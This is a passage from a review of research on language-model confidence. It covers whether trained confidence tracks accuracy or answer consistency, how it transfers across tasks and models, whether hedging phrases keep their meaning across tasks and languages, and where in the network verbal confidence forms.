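| MMLU-Pro or MedMCQA | All five datasets | −0.13 |

When models were trained on sums, their confidence followed accuracy on other sums but consistency on medicine and academic subjects. When they were trained on medicine or academic subjects, it followed consistency everywhere, including on sums. Being tested on arithmetic was therefore not enough to make confidence follow accuracy, which happened only when the models had also been trained on sums.

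The negative differences are small. Qwen's correlation with accuracy is still high, at 0.81, because a model that is usually right when it answers consistently can use consistency as a good substitute for accuracy.

Yax and colleagues also used a text-embedding model to measure how far each of 38,581 test questions was from the nearest 100 questions in each training set. As that distance grew, confidence tended to move away from the model's accuracy on the question and towards its consistency. The correlation between distance and this shift was 0.49, so distance accounts for about a quarter of the variation. Much of the effect may come from the sums, because the correlation fell to 0.07 in a later version of the experiment, where confidence on the sums no longer followed accuracy.

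### Consistency comes first

The two patterns appeared at different points in training. On every dataset, the correlation between confidence and consistency peaked early and then stayed about the same. On MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA, confidence on the training questions kept changing until it matched accuracy almost perfectly, while confidence on the held-out topics continued to follow consistency. On MedMCQA, this took eight passes through the training questions instead of one. The models seem to have memorised how they did on particular questions. On the sums, which are all much alike, confidence began to follow accuracy almost immediately for both training and test questions.

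Yax and colleagues retrained every model with the probe halfway through the network, because a probe on the final layer might track consistency only because the network computes its option probabilities from the same activations. The average correlation with accuracy fell from 0.73 to 0.55. On MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA, confidence followed consistency about as much as before, with a difference of −0.13. On the sums, the preference for accuracy fell from +0.27 to +0.02. The middle layers therefore already contain information about how consistent the answer will be, but following accuracy on the sums seems to depend on something in the later layers.

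### A report of settledness and a local record

Yax and colleagues interpret these results as reflecting the two kinds of metacognition introduced earlier, a general report of how consistent the model's outputs are and a local track record. They speculate that combining the two might come close to the best self-knowledge a model can have.

The general report misses errors the model makes consistently, because it can't tell them from equally consistent correct answers. Suppose the model gives its favoured option a probability of 0.94, as in the first and last rows of the four-option table, and that option is right on 80 of every 100 such questions in training. Average accuracy is 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.02, or about 0.76, so the rule's best prediction is 0.76 for all 100 questions, including the 20 where the favoured option is wrong. On a new topic where the favoured option is right only half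 the time, average accuracy drops to 0.48 but the prediction stays at 0.76.

Answers that a model gives consistently are often wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found a positive rank correlation between agreement among samples and the correctness of the majority answer in all twelve test conditions, but it was never above 0.6. In one comparison, GPT-4.1's majority answer was wrong in 48% of the cases where at least 80% of samples agreed.

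Letting the model check a finished answer may help a little. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), Gemma checked its own answers and confirmed 98% of the right ones, but also 68% of the wrong ones. The models in the experiment by Yax and colleagues could not do this, because they gave their confidence before answering.

The results on sums don't fit a simple record kept by category. All the held-out sums belong to one category, so such a record would give them the same confidence, but a correlation of 0.99 requires confidence to vary from sum to sum. The model may have learned a much finer record, for instance one based on the size of the numbers. Or, after training on about 100,000 graded sums, it may have learned to identify the correct option and compare it with the one the original model would choose. That would be error detection, though only for arithmetic. The importance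 of the later layers fits this second explanation, but the experiment doesn't test it.

It is also uncertain how far the findings extend. According to the paper, the models had between 3 and 9 billion parameters. The researchers compressed them to 4-bit precision and had them answer multiple-choice questions without reasoning. Reasoning might expose some errors, although in Althoubi's tests it made wrong answers agree with each other more often. The confidence is also a probe's output, so the experiment can show what information a model could draw on when it says "probably", but not whether it would use the word accordingly.

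### Earlier claims of general transfer

Two earlier studies give more reason to expect transfer. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained an extra output to predict the share that were correct. They also tried having the model write a percentage, but in early experiments this didn't bring the gains on new tasks they had hoped for.

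The table compares a 52-billion-parameter model trained only on trivia with one trained on the first four tasks.

| Task | AUROC, trivia only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier, trivia only | Brier, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Story completion | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| Python programming | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
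| School mathematics (not in training) | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.12 |

Training on trivia alone taught the model to rank arithmetic questions very well by how likely it was to answer them correctly, and programming and story questions less well. On new tasks its confidence was mostly too low. On story completion it was low for nearly every question, giving a Brier score of 0.43, far worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by writing "50%" each time. Kadavath and colleagues describe the generalisation as partial.

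Some of the researchers' other tests suggest that the model learned to estimate how consistently it would answer a question, and that this ability carried over to new kinds of prompts. The model gave itself an 18% chance of naming the state whose rodeo hall of fame was founded in 2013. When the researchers put a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, the figure rose to 78%, although the model had trained only on questions without added text. A record of past results by topic would not explain this change, because the topic is the same. An estimate of consistency would, because the model's sampled answers should converge once the answer is in the prompt.

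The results were similar when mathematics problems came with hints. Hints that led to the right answer raised P(IK) most, hints that led to a wrong answer raised it less, and hints from a different problem lowered it. The increase from misleading hints is the sort of mistake we would expect if P(IK) depends on how settled the model's answer is, because a bad hint can settle the model on a wrong answer.

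Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) report wider transfer in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*. They fine-tuned six Llama 2 and Mistral models on about 20,000 graded answers from 16 datasets. Each model receives a question and a finished answer, and its confidence is the probability it assigns to a token meaning "yes, correct". They tested three kinds of shift.

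- **Subject.** The training data contained almost no social science, yet confidence was about as good on social science as on other subjects.
- **Format.** Models trained on multiple-choice questions also did well on open-ended ones, and the reverse transfer was easier still. A small network trained on the model's unchanged activations failed to make the jump from multiple-choice to open-ended questions, so it mattered that training could alter the model itself.
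- **Questions with no answer.** Confidence was lower on unanswerable questions than with methods that need no training.

They then asked how much of this came from recognising the kind of question. They compare it to predicting the mistakes of a friend who speaks several languages. Someone who knew her error rate in each language could do this by recognising the language, without understanding a word. To test for this, they replaced the answers in the training data with wrong options and kept the original labels. The labels no longer had a connection with the answers, so a model could learn only which questions tend to be answered wrongly. A model trained on this data still performed about as well as the small network on unchanged activations, but clearly worse than a model trained on the real answers.

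This goes further than the tests by Lin and colleagues, who could rule out only a few features of sums as rival explanations. It shows that the models learned to compare answers with questions, as well as learning which questions are difficult. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) gives a larger role to the difficulty of the question. When it separated out cues in the question, the part of a predictor's success that reflected the model's own awareness was substantially smaller than earlier work had reported.

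### Can another model predict it just as well?

If a model's confidence draws on its internal state, the model should predict its own errors better than another model that has seen the same record of its results. Yax and colleagues trained each model only on its own accuracy, so they don't know whether another model could have predicted that accuracy, or the consistency, equally well.

Kadavath and colleagues ran a small test of this kind on two 12-billion-parameter models with different pre-training data, using trivia questions that only one of the models got right.

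| Average P(IK) | 650 questions only model A got right | 826 questions only model B got right |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.463 | 0.408 |
| Model B | 0.409 | 0.477 |

Each model was more confident on the questions it got right, but only by about 6 percentage points. Each model was also trained to predict the other's results. Model B was better than model A at predicting model B's results (AUROC 0.872 against 0.846), but the two models predicted model A's results equally well.

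Kapoor and colleagues found no advantage for a model judging itself. Mistral 7B detected Llama 2 7B's errors better than Llama 2 7B did. They conclude that what the models learn is probably not model-specific. However, their models judge finished answers, and a predictor with more knowledge can simply identify the wrong ones.

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, separated this effect by training two large models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B, to predict their own and each other's results on MMLU. When the predictor could see the answer, Qwen was better at judging both models, presumably because it knows more of the right answers. When the predictor saw only the question, neither model had an advantage in predicting itself. Llama correctly predicted its own success 77.6% of the time, and Qwen correctly predicted Llama's 78.2% of the time.

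These two percentages are weaker evidence than they look. Llama answered 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting success would have been right about as often as either model was. When neither model beats this simple rule, the test is unlikely to reveal a small private advantage.

The stronger evidence in the paper comes from Qwen3-8B trained on the graded answers of eight different models. It judged its own answers with an AUROC of 0.867, compared with 0.835 when trained only on its own, though it also saw about eight times as many answers. It reached 0.876 on Phi-3-mini, a model left out of its training, compared with 0.853 for a version trained on Phi-3-mini alone. Xiao and colleagues conclude that judging correctness is mostly a skill that applies across models and depends on having seen a history of right and wrong answers. Predictions also improved when the predictor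 could read the full response instead of only the chosen letter, so how a model words and explains an answer gives some indication of whether it is right.

However, models often fail on the same questions, which can hide what is particular to one model. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) found that pairs of similar-sized models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions. If one model's activations predict its own success, they will usually predict the other's too.

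The researchers trained probes to predict whether a model would answer correctly, from either its own activations or those of another model reading the same question. On the full test sets, the model's own activations generally gave no advantage. The researchers then scored the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, the model's own activations did better in all nine combinations of model and dataset, but the gain was small, about 5% of the gap between the best probe using another model's activations and a perfect score. On mathematics questions, the model's own activations gave no advantage.

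Choosing only these questions puts the outside probe at a disadvantage, because whatever it learned from the other model's signs of success now misleads it. This may exaggerate the gain. But the other model's activations could mislead the probe this way only if they contained signs specific to that model, so the result still supports the existence of some private information.

The gain on factual questions first appeared about a quarter to two-fifths of the way through the network. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that the gain reflects whether a particular model retrieves a fact. This fits Yax and colleagues' finding that a probe halfway through the network can already track consistency.

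Results on other kinds of self-prediction are also mixed. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found that a model predicts its own behaviour no better than a second model trained on the same data does. But *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's own explanations were more useful for predicting its behaviour than another model's.

### Is there a conflict?

The evidence for transfer mostly agrees with the account by Yax and colleagues. A confidence score that only follows consistency will still separate right answers from wrong ones on a new dataset if the model's consistent answers there are more often right. Kadavath, Kapoor and their colleagues measured average performance over whole datasets, and these averages can rise a lot even if confidence stays high on every consistent error.

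The failures of transfer also look much as this account predicts. How often a settled answer is right varies by subject, and a model can't learn that rate for a subject it has no record of. Its ranking of answers should therefore carry over better than its level of confidence. Kadavath and colleagues saw this on arithmetic, and both RLCR and a predictor that Xiao and colleagues trained on MMLU showed the same pattern. On trivia, the MMLU predictor's AUROC was 0.896, practically the same as for a predictor trained on trivia, but its ECE was 0.105 compared with 0.023. A correction fitted to 5% of the trivia data reduced its ECE to 0.031.

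The studies also differ in how similar their test questions were to their training questions. Kapoor and colleagues trained on 16 datasets, so even without social science, the training data probably included questions like many of those in the test. Their models also judged finished answers, so they could have detected errors that a model can't predict from the question alone, which Yax and colleagues didn't test.

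Researchers disagree about where the general signal comes from. Yax and colleagues describe it as the model reading its own state, whereas Xiao and colleagues think an outside model with enough examples can provide the same signal equally well. An estimate of how hard a question is for models in general would also rise and fall with consistency. Ashuach and colleagues' results suggest that most of the useful signal is shared across models and that a small part, at least for facts, is specific to the individual model. *Rewarding Doubt* claims "general confidence awareness". Such claims would conflict with the two-signal account only if they meant that a model can recognise its consistent errors on unfamiliar topics, which the paper's transfer scores don't show.

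Even the general part may be tied to the task used in training. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) trained models either to give a confidence figure for a single question or to compare their confidence between questions. Improvement at one task did not reliably carry over to the other. If the models could use a single estimate of confidence for both tasks, it should have. Training on both tasks together improved results on three new datasets, raising the AUROC for single questions by 0.03 and the score for comparisons from 0.67 to 0.73.

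More varied training might therefore produce a more general rule as well as more local ones. When Kadavath and colleagues added arithmetic, stories and programming to the trivia training data, AUROC on school mathematics rose from 0.62 to 0.75, although neither version of the model had trained on school mathematics. A local rule learned from arithmetic could explain some of the improvement, because the two subjects are similar. The broader training also changed the model from mostly underconfident to overconfident on the school mathematics problems.

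## Do hedges keep their meaning across tasks and languages?

Most experiments on transfer involved training models to state numerical confidence or training a probe, so they reveal little about phrases. A hedge such as "probably" helps users on every kind of question only if it always corresponds to about the same level of confidence. Researchers have checked this only in ordinary chat models, with no special training for faithful hedging, so their results show how models hedge after the usual training.

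### Scoring hedges by how people read them

Yona and colleagues tested three versions of Gemini and two of GPT, all now superseded, on questions from PopQA and Natural Questions. Their faithfulness score compares how decisive an answer would sound to a reader with the model's internal confidence. A plain average of this score is misleadingly high for a model that is usually confident. If the model asserts every answer and its internal confidence averages 0.8, its faithfulness also averages 0.8. They therefore introduced cMFG, which Eikema and colleagues later used. It sorts answers into ten groups by internal confidence and weights the groups equally, so a model that asserts everything scores 0.5.

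When the prompt only asked for an answer, none of the five models hedged, and they scored between 0.52 and 0.57. An instruction to hedge when uncertain raised Gemini Ultra's score on PopQA to 0.70, the best result in the study, but no model scored above 0.59 on Natural Questions with any prompt. Adding four sample answers to the prompt, two assertive and two hedged, gave GPT-4 its best score, 0.63, but lowered Gemini Ultra's score to 0.53.

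Even 0.70 is a weak score, because a model that drew its decisiveness evenly from the whole scale would score about 0.67. According to the paper, a model with random decisiveness would also score 0.5, but that is true only if the model switches between total certainty and total doubt. The correlation between wording and internal confidence was weak because the models hedged some answers that they gave consistently and asserted others that varied from sample to sample.

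This score depends on how people read each phrase. A model that wrote "perhaps" only with answers it gives every time would score badly, because people read "perhaps" as a sign of doubt. But its use of the word would be consistent, and a user who had learned this habit could rely on it.

### A dictionary for each model

Gabrielle Liu and Arman Cohan looked for such rules in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026). They tested 13 chat models, from Qwen3-0.6B to GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets, including ones on trivia, science exams, common misconceptions and logical inference. They prompted the models for short answers with at most one hedge per sentence, then used another model to pick out the hedges and merge close variants, such as "possible" and "possibly".

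They measured the internal confidence of each sentence from 20 new samples, which a judge model compared with the sentence. A phrase's value on a dataset is the average internal confidence of the sentences that contain it:

value of phrase = sum of internal confidence over its sentences / number of its sentences.

Suppose a model writes "probably" in four sentences, and 18, 14, 12 and 8 of the 20 new answers are consistent with them. The internal confidence for each sentence is the share of consistent answers, which gives 0.90, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.40. The value of "probably" is the average of these, 0.65. In the study, a phrase needed at least ten uses to be counted.

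Liu and Cohan tested the values on new answers. If "probably" has a value of 0.65 and appears in two new sentences with internal confidences of 0.80 and 0.40, the value is off by 0.15 and 0.25, an average error of 0.20. They averaged these errors over all phrases. Depending on the model, the average error was between 0.08 and 0.16 when the new answers came from the same dataset, and between 0.12 and 0.29 when they came from a different one.

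The table shows seven of the models. The last two columns give the rank correlation of the phrases between datasets, which is 1 if the phrases always come in the same order of confidence and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

| Model | Error within a task | Error across tasks | Rank correlation | Rank correlation, hedges only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
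| GPT-5 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.80 |

Across tasks, larger Qwen and Llama models have smaller errors than smaller models in the same family. The paper reports that this pattern is consistent within families, but across tasks GPT-5 has the same error as GPT-5 Nano, the smallest model in its family, and GPT-5 Mini has a lower error, 0.19. Within a task, Qwen3-32B's error of 0.11 is slightly larger than the 0.10 of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B.

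Within a dataset, the phrases also stand for similar levels of confidence. The standard deviation of these levels was between 8% and 29% of their average, even though internal confidence in single answers usually ranged from 0 to 1. A reader who knew the level for every phrase would therefore still learn fairly little from the model's choice of phrase.

### Rankings without the unhedged sentences

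The rank correlations in the fourth column indicate how well each model keeps its phrases in order. They are high for most models partly because Liu and Cohan counted "no hedge" as one of the phrases. When they left it out, the correlation fell for 11 of the 13 models, and the median for all 13 was 0.39. Qwen3-32B's fell from 0.88 to 0.27. The correlation rose slightly for Qwen3-1.7B and by 0.12 for Llama 3.3 70B.

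A single item can have this effect because each pair of datasets shares few phrases. Suppose a model uses four hedges, and their orders on two datasets have a rank correlation of 0. If unhedged sentences have the highest confidence on both datasets, adding them as a fifth item raises the correlation to 0.5. A model can therefore seem to order its hedges consistently when it mainly distinguishes hedged sentences from unhedged ones.

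That distinction is useful, and Cacioli's training produced roughly the same one in Gemma, whose stated confidence amounted to "probably right" or "probably wrong". But the distinction gives little reason to treat "likely" differently from "possibly" when the model moves to a new subject.

### A prompt meant to make hedges more faithful

Liu and Cohan also tested four models with a prompt that tells the model it has "high metacognitive sensitivity" and "excellent self-awareness" of its own confidence. Earlier work had found that this framing makes hedges, as people interpret them, more faithful.

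| Model | Spread of phrase values, ordinary prompt | Spread, new prompt | Error within a task, ordinary prompt | Error, new prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.13 |

The spread (the standard deviation of the values divided by their average) fell for all four models, so the phrases became harder to tell apart by the confidence behind them. Errors rose slightly within tasks, and across tasks they rose for three models and stayed the same for Llama. The rankings showed no clear trend.

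The paper concludes that a model's wording can match its confidence more closely, as people read it, without its phrases becoming more distinct. This could happen if the prompt changes how often the model uses each phrase. For example, if a model switches from "possibly" to "very likely" for answers it always gives, its wording will better match its confidence, but the phrases it still uses may all correspond to similar levels of confidence. The comparison doesn't test this explanation.

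### A fixed rule can produce changing averages

A phrase's value is an average that depends on both the model's rule for using the phrase and the questions it was answering. The increase in error from one task to another therefore does not by itself show that the phrase changed its meaning.

A made-up example, not from the paper, shows the problem. Suppose a model writes "probably" when, and only when, its internal confidence is between 0.5 and 0.8. On a hard dataset, its confidence in most "probably" answers is near 0.5, and on an easy one it is near 0.8.

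| "Probably" answers with internal confidence of | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.75 | Value of "probably" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard dataset | 60 | 30 | 10 | 0.60 |
| Easy dataset | 10 | 30 | 60 | 0.70 |

The value from the hard dataset is off by an average of 0.06 for answers from the same dataset and 0.11 for answers from the easy one. The error nearly doubles even though the rule is the same, and most of the increases in the study were proportionally similar. The 0.06 error within the task comes from the width of the range, so it isn't a fault either.

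Sampling adds further error. If the true chance of agreement is 0.65, estimates from 20 samples will miss it by nearly 0.09 on average. Some of the within-task error of 0.08 to 0.16 would therefore remain even if the model used its phrases with perfect consistency.

The same problem affects the paper's measure of how much each phrase's value varies between datasets, and the correlation between phrase values and accuracy, which was as high as 0.70. In the made-up example, "probably" has a higher value on the easy dataset, where the model is presumably right more often, so this correlation would be positive even though the rule never changes. The spread of values within a dataset also depends on the mix of questions.

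Rankings are more robust. If "possibly" covers confidence from 0.2 to 0.5 and "probably" covers 0.5 to 0.8, every value of "possibly" will be below every value of "probably", whatever the datasets. We can test for such a rule by checking this order, and the paper reports enough values for Qwen3-32B to do so. Some of these values follow.

| Qwen3-32B | SimpleQA | PopQA | HaluEval | TruthfulQA | SciQ |
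|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "probably" | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| "might" | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| "possibly" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

A range from 0.5 to 0.8 for "probably" can't produce an average of 0.96. Widening the range wouldn't solve the problem, because "possibly" averages 0.86 on SciQ, a set of school science questions, while "probably" averages 0.58 on SimpleQA's obscure facts, and no pair of separate ranges allows both. Qwen3-32B therefore doesn't choose between these phrases by comparing its internal confidence, as measured here, with fixed thresholds.

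The phrases keep some of their order. "Probably" has a higher value than "possibly" on all 11 datasets, by 0.03 to 0.43. The values of "probably" and "likely" never differ by more than 0.05, so which of them ranks higher on a given dataset may be mostly chance. Near-synonyms like these could account for part of the low rank correlation of 0.27. Qwen's choice of phrase seems to give some indication of how confident it is compared with its other answers to the same kind of question, but little indication of its actual level of confidence. Trained confidence figures also kept their ranking better than their level when transferred.

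### Other reasons for the drift

The prompt may have caused some of the high values on easy questions. It told models to convey their uncertainty "by precisely hedging" and to provide only the hedged answer, so a model that obeyed had to hedge even when it found the question trivial. Qwen3-32B, for example, wrote "It is likely that the gas used in carbonated beverages is carbon dioxide", although every new sample agreed. The models left some sentences unhedged, so they didn't always take the instruction literally, but the study can't show how often they would have written "likely" on easy questions without it.

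Internal confidence may also mean different things on different tasks. A completely undecided model will agree with itself about half the time on a yes-or-no question, but it would agree much less often when asked who wrote a film, because its answers could be scattered over dozens of names.

The judge model was also shown the hedge when it assessed whether a sentence was consistent with the new answers. This could make the result less clear, because a sentence like "It may be that 'Pen' refers to a specific book" is hard to contradict. The extraction of hedges was also imperfect. It counted GPT-5's answer that colder oceans "are often more hostile" to algae as hedged because of "often", which normally describes frequency rather than certainty. These problems probably affect only some of the sentences. The judge's decisions about consistency matched people's in 98% of 300 checked examples,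 but the people followed the same instruction as the judge.

### Comparing answers with equal confidence

A better design would compare the model's choice of hedge across datasets at similar levels of confidence. Researchers could take only the answers with internal confidence between 0.6 and 0.7, say, and count how often the model writes "possibly", "probably" or no hedge on each dataset. In the made-up example, the model writes "probably" for all of these answers on both datasets, so the comparison would correctly find no change. Yona and colleagues already group answers by confidence to calculate cMFG, and researchers could reuse those groups.

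This design would also detect a model that uses "probably" and "possibly" interchangeably, which the averages can't. Such a model might use each phrase at the same rate on every dataset, whatever its confidence. Readers could then infer nothing about its confidence from the phrase, and the average confidence for each phrase would match the average for the dataset. Comparing phrase choices at equal confidence would show no difference between datasets, but there would also be no difference between answers at 0.3 and 0.9.

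Twenty samples may be too few to match answers from an easy dataset with answers from a hard one. An answer that scores 0.8 on the easy dataset is more likely to have a true value above 0.8 than an answer with the same score on the hard dataset. Researchers could reduce this problem by selecting answers with one batch of samples and using another to check that the groups match. They would also need questions in the same format and enough doubtful answers on the easy dataset for the comparison.

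### The accuracy behind each phrase

Most users care more about whether "probably" means the answer is probably right than about a model's internal confidence. In *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025) scored each confidence phrase by the share of answers containing it that were correct. If a model writes "fairly certain" in 50 answers and 40 are right, the phrase scores 80%. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o and several small open-weight ones, on seven datasets ranging from commonsense and school mathematics to medicine and law.

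Researchers took each phrase's value from a dataset's training questions and used it as the model's confidence on test questions. The average calibration error was 8.2 percentage points when the test questions came from the same dataset and 17.7 when they came from a different one. When the researchers instead asked the models for a percentage, the error was 16.6 points.

The first of these figures has an unfair advantage over the last because it relies on the right answers to hundreds or thousands of similar questions, while the last uses the model's percentages unadjusted. Across datasets, that advantage mostly disappears, and a dictionary of phrases does slightly worse than asking the model for a number. Even within a dataset, GPT-4o's percentages had a smaller error than its phrases (7.6 points against 8.6).

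The phrases' ranking by accuracy also varied between datasets, with an average rank correlation of 0.21. The correlation was the same when Liu and colleagues kept only phrases with at least 100 uses, so the rough accuracy estimates for rare phrases probably don't explain the instability. Phrases were more stable in more accurate models, but seven models are too few to tell us much about why.

The phrases' values closely followed each model's overall accuracy on a dataset, with an average correlation of 0.76. Only 4 of the 49 combinations of model and dataset had any phrase that went with an accuracy below 10%.

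Liu and colleagues interpret the changing values as a sign that models don't robustly understand the phrases. The fixed-rule problem applies here too, and the values also change because a model's settled answers are right more often in some subjects than in others. A phrase could therefore consistently show how settled the model is on an answer, even though the answer's chance of being right varies by subject. Measuring internal confidence instead of accuracy, as Liu and Cohan do, removes the effect of these subject differences but not the fixed-rule problem.

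Whatever the cause, a user who has learned from trivia questions that a model is right three times out of four when it says "probably" can't assume the same rate for its legal answers.

### The same questions in five languages

Unlike a change of task, a change of language can leave the questions the same while the conventions for hedging change. Linguists have found that Japanese speakers hedge more by default than English speakers, while German and Mandarin speakers use more expressions of certainty. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) tested GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models on 7,494 multiple-choice questions from MMLU in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin.

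Each prompt contained ten sample answers, five expressing certainty and five expressing uncertainty, using phrases that speakers of the language had suggested. Three speakers of each language then rated GPT-4o's phrases as weak, moderate or strong. Classifiers trained on these ratings labelled the Llama models' phrases on the same scale.

GPT-4o's wording followed the conventions of each language. In Japanese, 59% of its phrases were weak, compared with about 4% in English. Strong phrases made up 42% in English, 53% in German and 80% in Mandarin. Its accuracy varied much less, from 76% in Mandarin to 81% in English. The researchers didn't measure internal confidence, which could also vary between languages, but it's hard to believe it varies enough to explain these figures. GPT-4o probably learned separate habits from the text of each language. Similarly, the models tested by Ulmer and colleagues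 hedged more when playing a citizen addressing a monarch.

The categories are not perfectly comparable, since different people rated each language. A plain "I think it's X" was among the most common weak phrases in Japanese, but raters classed its literal French and German equivalents as moderate. The phrases may convey different levels of certainty, or the raters may have applied different thresholds.

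Rathi and colleagues report that strong phrases accompanied wrong answers more often in languages other than English. The table compares this rate with each model's overall error rate on the same benchmark, calculated from the paper's accuracy figures.

| | English | French | German | Japanese | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, wrong overall | 19% | 24% | 22% | 23% | 24% |
| GPT-4o, wrong when the phrase is strong | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% | 18% |
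| Llama 3.1 70B, wrong overall | 33% | 42% | 66% | 54% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, wrong when the phrase is strong | 36% | 43% | 66% | 53% | not listed |

For Llama, the two rates were nearly the same in every language, so its strong phrases carried almost no information about whether an answer was right. Its high rate of confident errors in German mostly reflects its poor accuracy in that language. GPT-4o was wrong less often when it used strong phrases in all five languages. The difference was largest in English and smallest in Mandarin, where strong phrases were also the most common.

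GPT-4o's figures are less reliable than Llama's because it often failed to include a phrase as instructed. It included one in only 29% of its English answers and 23% of its Mandarin ones, compared with 89% in French. The researchers excluded the answers without a phrase, so those that remain may not be typical. The sample answers in the prompt could also have weakened any link between wording and accuracy. In the published English prompt, the answers marked "I don't know if it's C" and "It's definitely D" are both correct, so a model that imitated them would learn the format but not when each phrase applies.

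Readers also respond to the phrases differently across languages. In a second experiment, bilingual speakers of English and French, German or Japanese (45 for each pair) took the geography test that Zhou and colleagues had used to measure reliance on an AI's answers. Each person took half the test in English and half in their other language. Participants relied on answers with strong phrases 66% of the time in English and 79% in Japanese. The Japanese speakers also relied on hedged answers more in Japanese than in English.

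Rathi and colleagues roughly estimate how often a reader would accept a confidently worded error by multiplying the rate of reliance on strong phrases by the rate at which those phrases accompany errors. For GPT-4o, the estimate is 7.5% in English and 11.7% in Japanese, assuming that people would treat exam questions as they treated questions about capital cities. The extra hedges in Japanese don't remove this risk, because readers who expect a hedge in most sentences take less warning from it. To convey the same doubt in both languages, a model would have to choose a Japanese phrase that sounds more doubtful than a literal translation of the English one.

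## What happens inside a model when it states its confidence?

GPT-4o hedged far more in Japanese than in English on the same questions, but researchers can't tell from its wording whether its internal estimate of each answer differed too. They have to look at the model's activations, the numbers that each layer computes for each token. Activations can also show whether feedback during confidence training connects a model's words to information it already has about its answers, or only makes the model sound less sure.

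A probe, which reads information from the activations, shows only a correlation, because the model may never use what the probe finds. The other common methods change the computation, so they can show causation. Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations while the model writes, to see whether the output changes. Activation patching copies activations from one run into another, to test whether they carry enough information to change the output. Attention blocking stops one token from attending to another, which helps trace how information moves between tokens.

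### Confidence forms just after the answer

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) used all of these methods in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* to find out when a model works out its confidence. It might do so only when asked, by looking back at the question and answer, or it might form an estimate as it produces the answer and retrieve it later.

The main experiments used Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers, and questions from TriviaQA. The prompt gave a question and Gemma's earlier answer, then a line break, then a request to choose one of ten confidence classes from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and ended with "Confidence:". A token's activations can reflect only the text up to that point, so any confidence signal at the line break must have formed before the request.

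| Experiment | Line break after the answer | Final colon |
|---|---|---|
| Steer towards high or low confidence | Confidence shifts, most in layers 21–25 | Confidence shifts, most in layers 30–35 |
| Erase the answer, then restore this token's activations | Partial recovery, best at layer 25 | Almost full recovery, after layer 30 |
| Replace this token's activations with an average | Some disruption, most at layer 25 | Some disruption, after layer 30 |
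| Insert activations from another question | Confidence moves towards that question's, most at layer 26 | Same effect, in later layers |

The same interventions (steering, patching and averaging) had no effect at the token right after the line break or at the token just before the answer, whose activations produce the answer's first word. The last experiment in the table is the most convincing because the question and answer stay the same. Activations from a low-confidence question lowered Gemma's confidence in an answer it had rated highly, but activations from another high-confidence question did not.

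For attention blocking, the researchers used a shorter prompt that asked for a rating from 0 to 9. Preventing the final colon from drawing on the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than blocking an irrelevant token did. Preventing it from drawing on the line break changed up to 21%, so the information seems to pass from the answer to the line break and then to the rating. Nearly four in five ratings stayed the same, so there are probably other routes. Kumaran and colleagues describe the route through the line break as dominant but not the only one.

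The same pattern appeared in Qwen 2.5 7B, and in Gemma on mathematics and MMLU questions. It mostly held in Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter reasoning model, although averaging out the line break's activations made little difference there, apparently because the written reasoning contained the same information.

This may be one reason the position of a hedge matters. A model can use a signal that forms after the answer when it writes "Paris, I think", but not when it writes "I think it's Paris". The two studies of hedge placement described earlier had conflicting results, though, so this can't be the whole explanation.

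### More than token probabilities, but not more accurate

Gemma's stated confidence seems to reflect more than how probable the answer's tokens were. Kumaran and colleagues combined six measures of those probabilities, which explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence. The activations at the line break explained a further 38%. (In a separate analysis in the paper, these activations explained about 75% in total, so the share depends on how the probe is fitted.) Activations just before the answer explained only about 20%.

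The researchers conclude that Gemma evaluates its answer through a process partly separate from the one that produces it. A model that does this could in principle detect an error in an answer it has already produced.

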